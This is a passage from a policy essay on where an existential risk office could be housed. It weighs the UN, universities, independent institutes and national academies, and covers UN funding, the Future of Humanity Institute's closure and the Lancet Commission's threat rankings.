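The Millennium Project wanted the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, to order a feasibility study of the office rather than open it at once. It made the same request in an open letter to António Guterres, the Secretary-General. More than 200 people signed, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Oscar Arias, a Nobel laureate and former president of Costa Rica. Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, complained in its press release *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* that "immediate crises always seem to overrule the long-term concerns".

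On 2 September 2021, the campaigners delivered the letter, which asked for a feasibility study. According to *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (Di Berardo, 2022), Guterres replied by asking Glenn to meet Ayaka Suzuki, who directed the strategic planning unit in the Secretary-General's executive office.

On 10 September Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a programme for reforming the UN. In paragraph 98, which Di Berardo quotes, he wrote that the UN should better define and identify "the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face", but should not wait for agreed definitions before acting. He added that preparing for serious risks costs far less than failing to prepare.

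The campaigners exaggerated when they told their signatories that the thrust of their proposal was now in a UN report. Guterres shared their concern but proposed periodic reports on global risks, which need no permanent office. The letter arrived only eight days before the report was published, when the text must have been almost finished, so it probably had little influence on his proposal.

### What the UN has set up since 2021

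*Our Common Agenda* led to the UN Futures Lab, which the Secretary-General's executive office established in 2023. The Lab teaches UN staff to use foresight, a set of methods for thinking systematically about possible futures. It supports work on migration, food security, education, urban development, climate change and peace.

In its programme document for 2025, the UN Futures Lab (2024) requested $1,877,529, including about $1.55 million for staff. The total is less than half of what Ord's three lines of defence would cost Britain alone each year. All the money would go through UNOPS, the UN's project services arm, and none to the executive office. The Lab mentions a contribution from Spain, but lists among its risks that its central team has no donors and that current funding supports only a low level of service.

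The Lab's head joins weekly meetings with the executive office, so the Lab already has some of the access an existential risk office would want. But its 2025 targets were mostly about spreading foresight methods. It planned to grow its network of practitioners from 2,250 to 3,000 and to publish 15 scans of emerging issues instead of three. None of its four goals involves estimating the likelihood of a global catastrophe or checking whether anyone is ready for one.

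Guterres also wanted an emergency platform. According to the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, it would have convened automatically after a sudden catastrophe too large for states to handle, and coordinated the response across fields. Although it would not have been a permanent office, it would have given people somewhere to send a warning.

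In *The Pact for the Future* (2024), an agreement on international cooperation, member states asked the Secretary-General to consult them about better ways to respond to complex global shocks, but they did not create the platform. They may have disliked having a mechanism that could start without their approval. By mid-2025, according to the United Nations' progress page *Action 54(a)*, an internal team had written a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms and proposed definitions. The next step was to consult member states. Four years after *Our Common Agenda*, the UN was still defining a complex global shock, although Guterres had warned against waiting for definitions.

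The UN has made slightly more progress on representing future generations. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project described efforts to create a High Commissioner for them as stalled, but in March 2025 Guterres said he would appoint a special envoy for future generations later that year, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025). An envoy could speak for people not yet born, but would need analysts to identify the dangers that matter most to them.

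The scientific panel on AI is the strongest of the new bodies. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, though the United States later opposed the appointment of its members. They serve three-year terms as individuals, not as their governments' representatives. Their yearly report can assess risks but not prescribe policies. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and nuclear command, which an existential risk office would want to examine.

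The UN has also expanded its work on AI policy. Digital Watch's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* describes a lab that was to write a paper for member states before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva in July 2026. The UN has a panel, a lab and a regular meeting on AI, but nobody there has the job of comparing AI with other threats.

### What the Global Risk Report found

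The closest the UN has come to such a comparison is its Global Risk Report. The first edition used data from 2024, and the second came out on 15 September 2026. For the second edition, the UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries between 19 February and 24 April. They worked in governments, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations.

Respondents assessed 28 risks in five groups: political, technological, economic, environmental and societal. For each risk, they judged how likely and severe it was, how soon it might happen, how ready international institutions were, and what helped or hindered a response.

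Survey respondents thought institutions were least ready for technological risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports the preparedness rankings, from 1 (best prepared) to 28. The concentration of power through technology ranked 22nd, AI and other frontier technologies 24th, a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. According to allAfrica, large-scale war was the only risk among the worst six on all four of the survey's main measures (importance, imminence, links with other risks and lack of preparation).

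Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* reports that respondents also rated international institutions better at detecting risks and issuing warnings than at reducing them. This supports having a UN office assess risks and issue warnings before it attempts anything more ambitious. Respondents named weak coordination, lack of political agreement and declining trust as the main obstacles, and 86 per cent said there was too little money for reducing risks. They still considered joint action by governments the most effective response.

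The survey measures opinion, as its report states, and its respondents are not a random sample of the world's people. Some work for the institutions they were rating. The results on pandemics show why opinion is a poor guide to priorities. Between the two surveys, the perceived importance of biological risks fell more than that of any other risk, and they dropped out of the top ten in every region, although the danger had not lessened in those two years. RAND found that the danger of severe pandemics was rising, and Shulman and Thornley would spend most of their prevention money on it.

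According to the report, risks that attract less attention often lose funding too. A permanent office could counter this by publishing its own estimates next to the survey results and explaining where they differ. Governments could then see when a risk had slipped down the list only because Covid-19 was no longer in the news.

### Four ways to create the office

The UN could create an existential risk office by four routes, which differ in who must agree and who pays.

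| Route | Who must agree | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's decision | The Secretary-General, if the office needs no new posts in the regular budget | Existing budgets or voluntary donors | A successor can reverse it |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of states voting, or two-thirds on budget questions | All member states, through their dues | Cannot bind governments |
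| Security Council resolution | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto by a permanent member | Normally all member states, through dues | Any of five states can block it |
| Treaty | Every state that joins | The states that join | Takes years, and dangerous states can stay out |

The Secretary-General can act fastest. He or she runs the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and can rearrange teams or open a small unit with donated money. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) reports that in April the UN's leadership chose strategic foresight as one of three pilot "knowledge hubs", which pool expertise from different UN bodies, without expecting a decision by member states. An existential risk unit could start in much the same way, but without a mandate from member states it would depend on the Secretary-General's interest.

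A General Assembly resolution would give the office its mandate and a claim on the UN's regular budget. The Assembly controls that budget, and its resolutions, though not legally binding, nearly always reflect world opinion, according to AP's *Bangladesh's foreign minister defeats Cyprus' ambassador to be UN General Assembly president* (2026). A few hostile governments cannot block a resolution. When Russia and six co-sponsors tried to amend the Pact for the Future on the day of its adoption, the Assembly rejected their text by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). Funding would be harder to secure, because member states usually try to agree the budget by consensus, and a large contributor can hold up the negotiations.

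The Security Council could give the office more power, since it can make decisions that bind every state. The Global Priorities Project doubted whether the Council's responsibility for peace and security extends to existential risk in general. That responsibility plainly covers some of the risks, and in 2004 the Council ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and set up a committee to follow their progress. A supervolcano would be harder to describe as a threat to peace. Each of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) has a large nuclear arsenal, leading AI companies or both, and could veto an office that might criticise it.

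A treaty could let the office inspect laboratories or weapons sites, because the states that joined would have agreed to inspections. But treaties are slow even for small changes. A member state first proposed banning blinding laser weapons in 1986. The protocol took effect 12 years later, and after 30 years only 107 states had signed it. A treaty on existential risk would cover much more and face stronger opposition, and the states with the most dangerous programmes could refuse to join.

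The Secretary-General should open the office, and a supportive government should then ask the General Assembly for a resolution to protect it. An office that only assesses and warns does not need a treaty. If member states later want it to inspect anything, they can negotiate a treaty for that purpose.

### The executive office, the disaster office or a new agency

The Secretary-General's executive office is the best place from which to issue warnings about existential risks. The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten international peace to the Security Council, and nobody else in the Secretariat has that power. The executive office also works with every part of the UN, so a team there could ask health, disarmament and climate officials for information without seeming to take sides.

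A unit under the Secretary-General would have the same weakness as one in a prime minister's department. Its head would work for someone who needs the support of powerful governments and might want a second term. The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but it does not stop a Secretary-General from quietly shelving a report that would anger one. A General Assembly resolution could reduce this risk by requiring the unit to send its findings directly to member states.

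The disaster risk office has more relevant experience. Its staff already help governments assess hazards and plan for them, and the Futures Lab supported its 2025 global assessment of risks. But its work follows the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement that covers small and large disasters but, as the Global Priorities Project noted, does not discuss existential risks. A team there would be well placed to study volcanoes and crop failures. It would be badly placed to warn nuclear powers about the global danger of their missiles, because the office's staff have little to do with arms control.

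A new specialised agency would have the most independence. Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization have their own founding treaties, governing bodies and budgets, so the Secretary-General cannot close them or edit their reports. But they are very hard to create, and governments are now asking the UN to merge bodies and remove duplication. The Global Priorities Project suggested separating the office from its host only after it had proved its value. Under present conditions, separation could take decades.

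The Secretary-General could also appoint a high-level panel, which the Project mentioned as an alternative. Panels can attract well-known members and finish within a year or two. But they normally disband after reporting, so a panel could help design the office but could not replace it.

### Membership, votes and vetoes

The UN would represent far more of the world's people than any other possible home for the office. The governments of Nigeria and Indonesia, for example, could help write its mandate, question its head and vote on its budget, while their people would have no part in running an office in Washington.

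Governments represent their people's views imperfectly, however. China does not hold competitive national elections, and many other UN members are not democracies. Buchanan and Keohane did not consider the consent of such governments sufficient. Limiting the office to democracies would solve that problem but exclude China and Russia, and without their cooperation the office could learn little about Chinese laboratories or Russian missiles.

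A UN office could hardly investigate how surveillance technology might make a dictatorship permanent without offending several of the undemocratic member governments that fund it. It would probably avoid the study of permanent tyranny, and researchers elsewhere would have to take it up.

Giving each country an equal vote also gives people very unequal weight. India has more than 1.4 billion inhabitants and Tuvalu about 10,000, and each has one vote in the Assembly. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's people. But if votes were weighted by population, China and India would together hold about a third of them, while small island states facing the worst effects of climate change would have almost none. Equal votes are tolerable for an office that issues advice, but an office that gave orders would need a better rule.

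The Assembly could create the office without facing a veto, but the veto would still affect who runs the UN. The Assembly can appoint a Secretary-General only on the Security Council's recommendation, which requires nine votes and no veto. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received 11 favourable votes out of 15 on 30 November 2026, but that two of the four votes against her came from permanent members. Either member could block her appointment. Anyone who wants to lead the UN therefore has good reason not to offend the five permanent members, the states that an existential risk office would most often have to criticise.

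Despite these defects, a UN office could publish estimates and warnings with a stronger claim to speak for everyone than any national office has. It could also bring governments together, since they already meet at the UN. But the defects would leave it with a weak claim to issue binding rules, because some of the governments behind those rules do not represent their own people and five governments could exempt themselves.

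### Money and staff

The UN has too little cash to take on new work easily. By the end of 2025 member states owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, and collections that year had covered only 76.7 per cent of the amount due, according to Fox News' *UN faces severe cash crisis as Trump admin ramps up pressure*. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports that the organisation began 2026 with no cash reserves. By the end of April unpaid dues to the regular budget had reached about $2.8 billion. Debts for peacekeeping and two international tribunals brought the total above $6.5 billion.

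The UN has cut spending in response. Guterres proposed reducing the 2026 regular budget by 15 per cent and staff by nearly 19 per cent. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* reports that by October the Secretariat had given up 3,116 posts and Guterres was asking for a further cut of $40.8 million in 2027. In July an official in Geneva said that the UN was planning no more layoffs for now, according to Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026).

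Cuts alone cannot solve the problem, because the UN is short of payments as well as inefficient. Its rules have made the shortage worse by requiring it to return any unspent part of its budget to member states, even if they never paid that money in. Guterres called this a "Kafkaesque cycle". A senior diplomat who spoke to Fox News put much of the blame on Guterres, for delaying reforms that large contributors had wanted for years and then making cuts across the board. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) sorts possible reforms by who has the authority to carry them out. Rules like the one on unspent money can be changed only by the Assembly, not by the Secretary-General.

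The United States owes the UN billions of dollars and is leaving many UN bodies, so the UN's shortage of money will be hard to end soon. An existential risk office funded from dues would probably receive less than its approved budget. If the General Assembly approved $10 million for the office and the UN spread a shortfall like that of 2025 evenly, the office would get about $7.7 million. It might get even less if managers protected peacekeeping and food aid first.

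The office could instead rely on donations, as the Futures Lab does. Donors can pay quickly without the Assembly's permission, but they can also withdraw. A single rich donor, whether a government or a philanthropist, could steer the office towards its favourite risk. Several medium-sized countries could commit to sharing the cost for five years or more, so that no donor could close the office by withdrawing.

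An office three times the size of the Futures Lab would cost about $5.6 million a year, or 0.16 per cent of the UN's 2026 regular budget, which is a small sum even for a poor UN. That would not pay for specialists on every major risk, so the office would have to borrow experts from UN agencies and rely on outside research. The UN therefore passes the test of resources only if the office is modest and the money arrives.

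### A Secretary-General who has yet to be chosen

António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the UN has not chosen a successor, so it is not yet known whether the next Secretary-General would help or harm the proposal. The Security Council had held ten polls by 4 December without agreeing on any of the eight candidates, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had fewer favourable votes than Rebeca Grynspan, but only one permanent member opposed Nusseibeh. Some diplomats expected an under-secretary-general to take over temporarily if the deadlock continued.

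Two candidates for secretary-general outside the leading group described some of their priorities in August. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Olara Otunnu of Uganda put the spread of deadly conflicts first and spoke of using the opportunities of AI. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian diplomat, wanted to prevent war and protect human dignity in the age of AI. These aims fit with an existential risk office but don't commit either candidate to opening one.

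Grynspan has a more direct connection with the subject. As head of the UN's trade and development body, she co-leads the project that includes the foresight hub. But the project is meant to pool expertise on development, so her role in it is little evidence of an interest in extinction.

The delay has one advantage for supporters of the office if the deadlock brings in new candidates, because a sympathetic government could ask each of them in public whether they would open such a unit. Candidates have to publish a vision statement and answer questions in webcast dialogues, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. A caretaker Secretary-General would be much less likely to start anything new.

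### Whether a weak office would be worse than none

The Global Priorities Project warned that a weak UN office might do harm, because other bodies could decide that existential risks were no longer their responsibility while the office lacked the power to address them. The Cabinet Office raised a similar worry in Britain, but the danger is greater at the UN, where an office would have less money and no authority over governments. A finance minister could also cite the UN office as a reason not to fund a national one.

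Nobody has much evidence on how often this happens. The Project gave the same warning about commissioners for future generations, but admitted that few countries had tried them and that those countries were unlike most others. It also thought a UN effort could achieve nothing, or could prove decisive if it persuaded even one senior person to make preventing extinction their mission.

A UN office could make other bodies complacent, and the harm would depend on what those bodies already do. The World Health Organization works on pandemics, and it might spend less on the most extreme ones if another office appeared to be handling them. But no UN body compares pandemics with nuclear war and AI, so an office that did so would not lead another body to stop. The risk of complacency is therefore lowest if the office only assesses the dangers, and it rises if the office claims to manage them.

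The office's name should refer to assessment and warning, because a dozen analysts could not deliver the reduction implied by "Office of Existential Risk Reduction." The office should also publish a list each year showing which agency or government is responsible for preventing each catastrophe, and which catastrophes are nobody's responsibility. That would make it harder for agencies and governments to hand their duties to the office without anyone noticing.

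The UN should open a small unit of this kind in the Secretary-General's executive office once several governments have promised to fund it for at least five years. If they will not promise even a few million dollars a year, it would be better for existing agencies to cover the worst cases than to open an office that cannot do its job.

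## Placing the office in a university or an independent organisation

A university or charity can open an existential risk office without government permission, and several have done so. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) dates Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to 2005, and CSER in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) to 2011. People at these organisations have also developed many of the plans for housing an office elsewhere. Ord was at FHI when he proposed three lines of defence for Britain, and other FHI researchers helped to write the Global Priorities Project's report.

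### What an outside body can and cannot do

An outside body can study any danger it likes and publish the results without a minister's approval. It can also bring together people who would find it hard to meet officially. *Reducing global risks*, the charity Founders Pledge's account of its own grants, reports that the charity's money let the Pacific Forum, a think tank, restart unofficial talks on nuclear strategy between Americans and Chinese. The group met in person for the first time in five years. People in such talks can explore ideas that a serving diplomat could not, because nothing they say commits a government.

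Outsiders can influence laws too. Founders Pledge gave $550,000 to help launch the advocacy group Global Shield. In September 2024, Global Shield brought members of Congress together with staff from FEMA and RAND to discuss how to carry out the 2022 law. Founders Pledge also reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's plans to keep itself running, similar to a report that Congress had dropped from the 2022 law. A donor has reason to exaggerate the success of its grants, but the example suggests that a small group can help restore some of what Congress cuts from a law.

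An outside body can't read secret files unless a government clears its staff, as the US government does for some RAND employees. It also can't make a ministry answer questions. It can spend only its own money, so if it concludes that hospitals need more masks, it has to persuade someone else to buy them.

### Three organisations compared

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine best known for its Doomsday Clock, is much older than CSER or GCRI and reaches far more people.

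| Organisation | Who runs it | Main funding | Size | Example of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | University of Cambridge | Foundations and individual donors | A few dozen people | Reviewed the subject for the UN's disaster risk office |
| GCRI | Its own directors, outside any university | Private grants and donations | A handful of people | Funded a report on policies that cover many risks at once |
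| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | An independent non-profit with its own board | Foundations, donors and subscribers | A small staff, with volunteer expert boards | The Doomsday Clock |

CSER has the best access to officials. One of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, sits in the House of Lords and was a member of the 2021 committee. The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies worldwide, commissioned the review by CSER's Sundaram and Mani. But CSER could not have done much if these officials had not chosen to listen.

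GCRI's influence has been less direct. It paid Rumtin Sepasspour, a former Australian government official, to write a 2023 report on measures that help against several catastrophes at once, such as better warning systems. Sepasspour also co-founded Global Shield, which has promoted the same approach in Congress.

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and its Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. A board of experts now reviews the clock each year, and in January 2026 they moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Newspapers around the world reported the change, and no government risk register gets that much attention. But a minute on the clock does not stand for any particular probability, so nobody can check whether 85 seconds is right. The clock also did not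 move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the editors could react. An office could use a single memorable figure too, but it should publish the estimates behind it.

None of the three could pay for specialists on every major risk. The Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks has given $2.1 million to 12 organisations and projects, an average of $175,000, which might pay one or two specialists for a year.

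### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, but not for lack of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, approved up to £13.4 million for the institute over three years. But FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute's farewell statement says that in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

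Oxford gave little explanation beyond saying that it regularly considers how best to organise its research. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, called the closure "death by bureaucracy". In a final report on the institute, the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also admitted that FHI had not put enough effort into its relationship with the faculty. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The controversy may have influenced the final decision, but it can't explain the freeze, which began in 2020.

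The faculty may have had good reasons. It was responsible for FHI's staff and money, and a department that mainly teaches philosophy might not want to manage a fast-growing institute that studied pandemics and computer science. But the faculty could close FHI by refusing new money and letting contracts expire, without anyone having to show that its research was poor.

A donor can't rescue an office if its host won't let it spend the money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, became an independent organisation in 2021 and survived FHI's closure. The Bulletin has survived since 1945 without belonging to a university. These cases show that belonging to a famous university doesn't guarantee that an office will last, but two survivors and one closure are too few to prove that independent bodies last longer, especially as nobody keeps a good record of the small charities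 that fail.

### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, convened by the medical journal, published one of the broadest comparisons of threats made outside government. It had hoped to finish in 2024. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray said that the members included current and former heads of state, leaders of public health institutions, funders and young people. The commission had 35 members by the end, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

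The Commission started with hundreds of possible threats and used three criteria, listed by Business Today, to reduce them to 17. A threat had to be capable of causing the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, about twice the loss from Covid-19. There also had to be enough data to model it, and governments had to be able to do something about it. For each threat, the Commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one and counted the difference in years of healthy life.

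| Threat | Healthy years that action could save by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

By this measure, obesity matters more than twice as much as nuclear war. The measure counts only health lost by people who exist, so it leaves out the generations who would never be born after an extinction. The Commission therefore put nuclear conflict and malicious AI in a separate group at the top of its list, because it thought they were the only two threats that could cause human extinction this century.

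The Commission's criteria would suit a health ministry better than an existential risk office, because requiring data tends to exclude unprecedented dangers. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, might evade immune systems. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission left it out because nobody has made it yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. An existential risk office should study such a threat because there is still time to prevent it.

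The Commission included AI on its list even though there has been no global AI disaster to measure. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that it relied on a 2022 tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recently gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within ten years. The Commission was right to include AI, but its figure for healthy years lost looks more exact than it can be. The category is also broader than its name, since Common Dreams quotes a passage that includes AI systems escaping human control, which need not involve malice.

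The Commission asked for stronger health systems, more investment in new technology and a permanent monitor of global threats. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* describes the monitor as a rolling yearly review. Countries would need to track threats across health, climate, finance, defence and technology. A health ministry cannot do that alone, so a government that followed the advice would need a dedicated unit similar to those proposed for New Zealand and Britain. The Commission also wrote that public health has many examples of known threats and existing plans that did not lead to effective action, a problem that a panel of experts can point out but only governments can fix.

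### Who defines the risks

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at FHI and CSER respectively when they strongly criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its founders had built their own values into the definition of existential risk. The founders tended to believe that technology should transform human beings, that the far future matters enormously, and that a larger happy population is better than a smaller one. Cremer and Kemp called this combination the "techno-utopian approach". Few people hold it, but it affects which dangers researchers study and which remedies they consider acceptable.

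Bostrom's early work supports the charge. Sundaram and Mani note that Bostrom counted ageing as a global catastrophic risk, and link this to transhumanism. Jebari has argued that research into longer lives might itself make catastrophes more likely. Cremer and Kemp worried more about the remedies for such risks. Bostrom has discussed near-total surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation, and people who care less about a vast future population might think this far too great a sacrifice. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from any one theory of ethics, and the public to help decide which risks are acceptable.

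The researchers also come from a small part of the world. In a search of English-language publications up to 2024, Sundaram and Mani found authors from the United States or Britain on 64.8% of papers, from southern and south-eastern Asia on 3.6% and from Africa on 1.1%, although more than half of the world's people live in those last two regions. They found no institution in Asia or Africa devoted to these risks. The search was crude and missed work in other languages, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to explain such a large gap.

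There are even fewer donors. In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, the movement that provides much of this field's money. More than four-fifths of it belonged to either Moskovitz and Tuna or the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money was also meant for other causes, such as global poverty. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable fund, which had committed about $160 million by that September, stopped paying.

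A donor can also have a financial stake in a company that the office would have to judge. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and co-founded CSER, led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn has warned about AI for many years, so he may have invested as much to influence the company as to make a profit. But an office that depended on such a donor would struggle to convince the public that it judged Anthropic fairly.

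Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, partly because some colleagues feared that funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. That fear could keep other researchers quiet even if no funder would have done so.

### How well the replies work

Peer review is a partial answer. Reviewers can catch a bad calculation or a missing source before publication. But they don't usually choose the topic, and those who share an author's assumptions may not notice them. Sundaram and Mani also observe that much of the field's work appears in reports, online forums and shared documents, which journals never review.

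More donors would help, because researchers who lose one grant could apply elsewhere. The Bulletin can also raise money from its readers. Most of the Lancet Commission's members came from outside existential risk studies, so it may offer independent support for putting nuclear war and AI at the top of the list. That support is weaker for AI, because Open Philanthropy helped fund the tournament that produced the AI estimates. IHME also has a dominant donor, the Gates Foundation.

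Cremer and Kemp's objection applies more to the definition of existential risk than to most of the work. For example, Shulman and Thornley's case for a large prevention programme holds even if we count only Americans alive today. Someone who rejects every part of the techno-utopian approach can still want to prevent a pandemic that kills five billion people.

Early warnings also often come from small groups of outsiders. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The industry disputed their work for years, but in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, warned against making it. Open Philanthropy supported that work. A broad and representative panel might still not have given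 the warning, since the Lancet Commission considered mirror life almost two years later and set it aside.

But being good at noticing neglected dangers does not give a group the right to set priorities for everyone. A more varied group also notices different dangers. The Lancet Commission included cuts to international health aid, a threat that existential risk researchers seldom discuss. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) reports that a sharp reduction could lead to the loss of up to 1.5 billion healthy years of life, nearly 70 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The world needs several outside bodies with different members and donors, and governments should not treat any one of them as the official voice on existential risk.

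### Whether academic freedom is a form of accountability

Universities sometimes defend their independence by pointing out that scholars constantly criticise one another. Grant and Keohane call this peer accountability, and it can ruin a researcher's reputation. The people with power over a researcher's job or work have other grounds for using that power.

| Who | What they can do | On what grounds |
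|---|---|---|
| University | Dismiss a permanent scholar | Misconduct, inability to do the job or redundancy, after a formal process |
| University | Let a temporary contract expire | Lack of money or a change of priorities |
| Donor | Refuse the next grant | Almost any |
| Journal | Correct or retract a paper | Serious error or fraud |
| Charity regulator | Investigate the trustees | Misuse of money or neglect of the charity's purpose |

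Academic freedom protects scholars from punishment for their opinions. In Britain, a 1988 law required universities to let academics express unpopular views without risking their jobs. This protects an office's independence but does not make it accountable to anyone. The protection is also weakest for staff on temporary contracts, who need it most, because a university can end their contracts without giving any opinion of their work. Research centres tend to employ staff this way, as FHI did.

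The public has hardly any power over a university or an independent organisation. British universities have to answer freedom of information requests, though most charities do not. But people harmed by a false alarm could only complain to the university or the charity's board, and could not force either to act. This lack of public control is tolerable while these bodies only offer opinions, but it would not be if a government let one of them decide which programmes to fund.

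### National academies as a sturdier host

A national academy of sciences has some of the advantages of a university and fewer of its weaknesses. The US Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government, but its members, not the president, elect new members. Government departments request studies and usually pay for them. The academy then chooses a committee, checks the experts for conflicts of interest and sends the draft to outside reviewers. Some committees can read classified material. In 2025, at the request of Congress, the National Academies published a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war. A defence ministry might not want to publish on that subject.

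Academies can also work across borders. American academy members have held private talks on arms control with Soviet, and later Russian, scientists since the early 1980s. In 2024 the academy and Founders Pledge designed a forum, with a $429,000 grant, where officials and organisers of unofficial talks between the United States, Russia and China could compare notes twice a year. In 2010 a council of academies from several countries reviewed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose members are governments, after one of the panel's reports gave a wrong date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers. The council recommended stricter review and rules on conflicts of interest. It could also review an existential risk office, as the Auditor-General might in New Zealand.

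The US academies depend heavily on federal contracts, and they laid off staff in 2025 after the government cancelled some of those contracts. Their studies often take more than a year, which is too slow for AI, and their committees normally disband after reporting. Academy members also choose one another, mostly from leading universities, so an academy would do little to answer Cremer and Kemp's criticism.

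An academy could avoid some of these problems by keeping a permanent committee on extreme risks, with its own endowment and a duty to publish every year. The committee would be harder to close than a university centre, because no single faculty could end it, and it would have better access to secret information than most charities. A worldwide network of more than 140 academies includes many in Africa and Asia, where Sundaram and Mani found no existential risk institutes. Academies there could nominate committee members, which would give foreign scientists, but not the foreign public, a formal say.

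## Comparing the homes and dividing the work

No home passes all six tests (access, resources, independence, representation, answerability and durability), so the best choice depends on what the office is for. Rough scores for each home show how much the choice varies, and they suggest that several homes could share the work better than one could do it alone.

### A scoring example

The scores in this table are illustrative. They run from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) and rate each home as a base for work on risks to the whole world.

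| Home | Access | Resources | Independence | Representation | Answerability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive office | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| UN Secretariat office | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Independent institute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| National parliamentary commissioner | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

An office in the White House scores 5 for access because it would be close to the president and could read American intelligence. It also scores 5 for resources because Congress could easily afford it, although the government funds no standing team at present. It scores 1 for independence because the president could dismiss its head over an unwelcome finding, and 1 for representation because foreigners would have no say in it. Answerability scores 3 because Congress could cut the office's budget but would find it hard to question White House staff. Durability scores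 2 because of what happened to the White House pandemic office.

A UN office could reach the Secretary-General, but it could not read national secrets or make a government act. It would also depend on dues that many states pay late or not at all. Its staff would be barred from taking instructions from governments, but the Secretary-General needs the support of the five permanent members of the Security Council, so 3 is a fair score for independence. Representation gets a 4 because nearly every government has a vote, though some governments do not represent their own people. Answerability gets a 3 because governments could question the office but ordinary people could not. The 4 for durability assumes that the General Assembly creates the office by resolution, so that no single government can close it.

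An independent institute can publish what it likes, but it has to please its donors, so it gets a 4 for independence. It has no right to see secret files or to demand an answer from a ministry. Most researchers in the field work in a few rich countries, and the public has almost no power over them. An independent institute scores low for durability because Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has lasted since 1945.

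The parliamentary commissioner gets middling scores for access, resources and independence. The post would have legal powers and tax money, but ministers could ignore its advice and parliament would control its budget. It scores 5 for answerability because elected members could question the commissioner and appoint someone else. A new majority could cut off its funding, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

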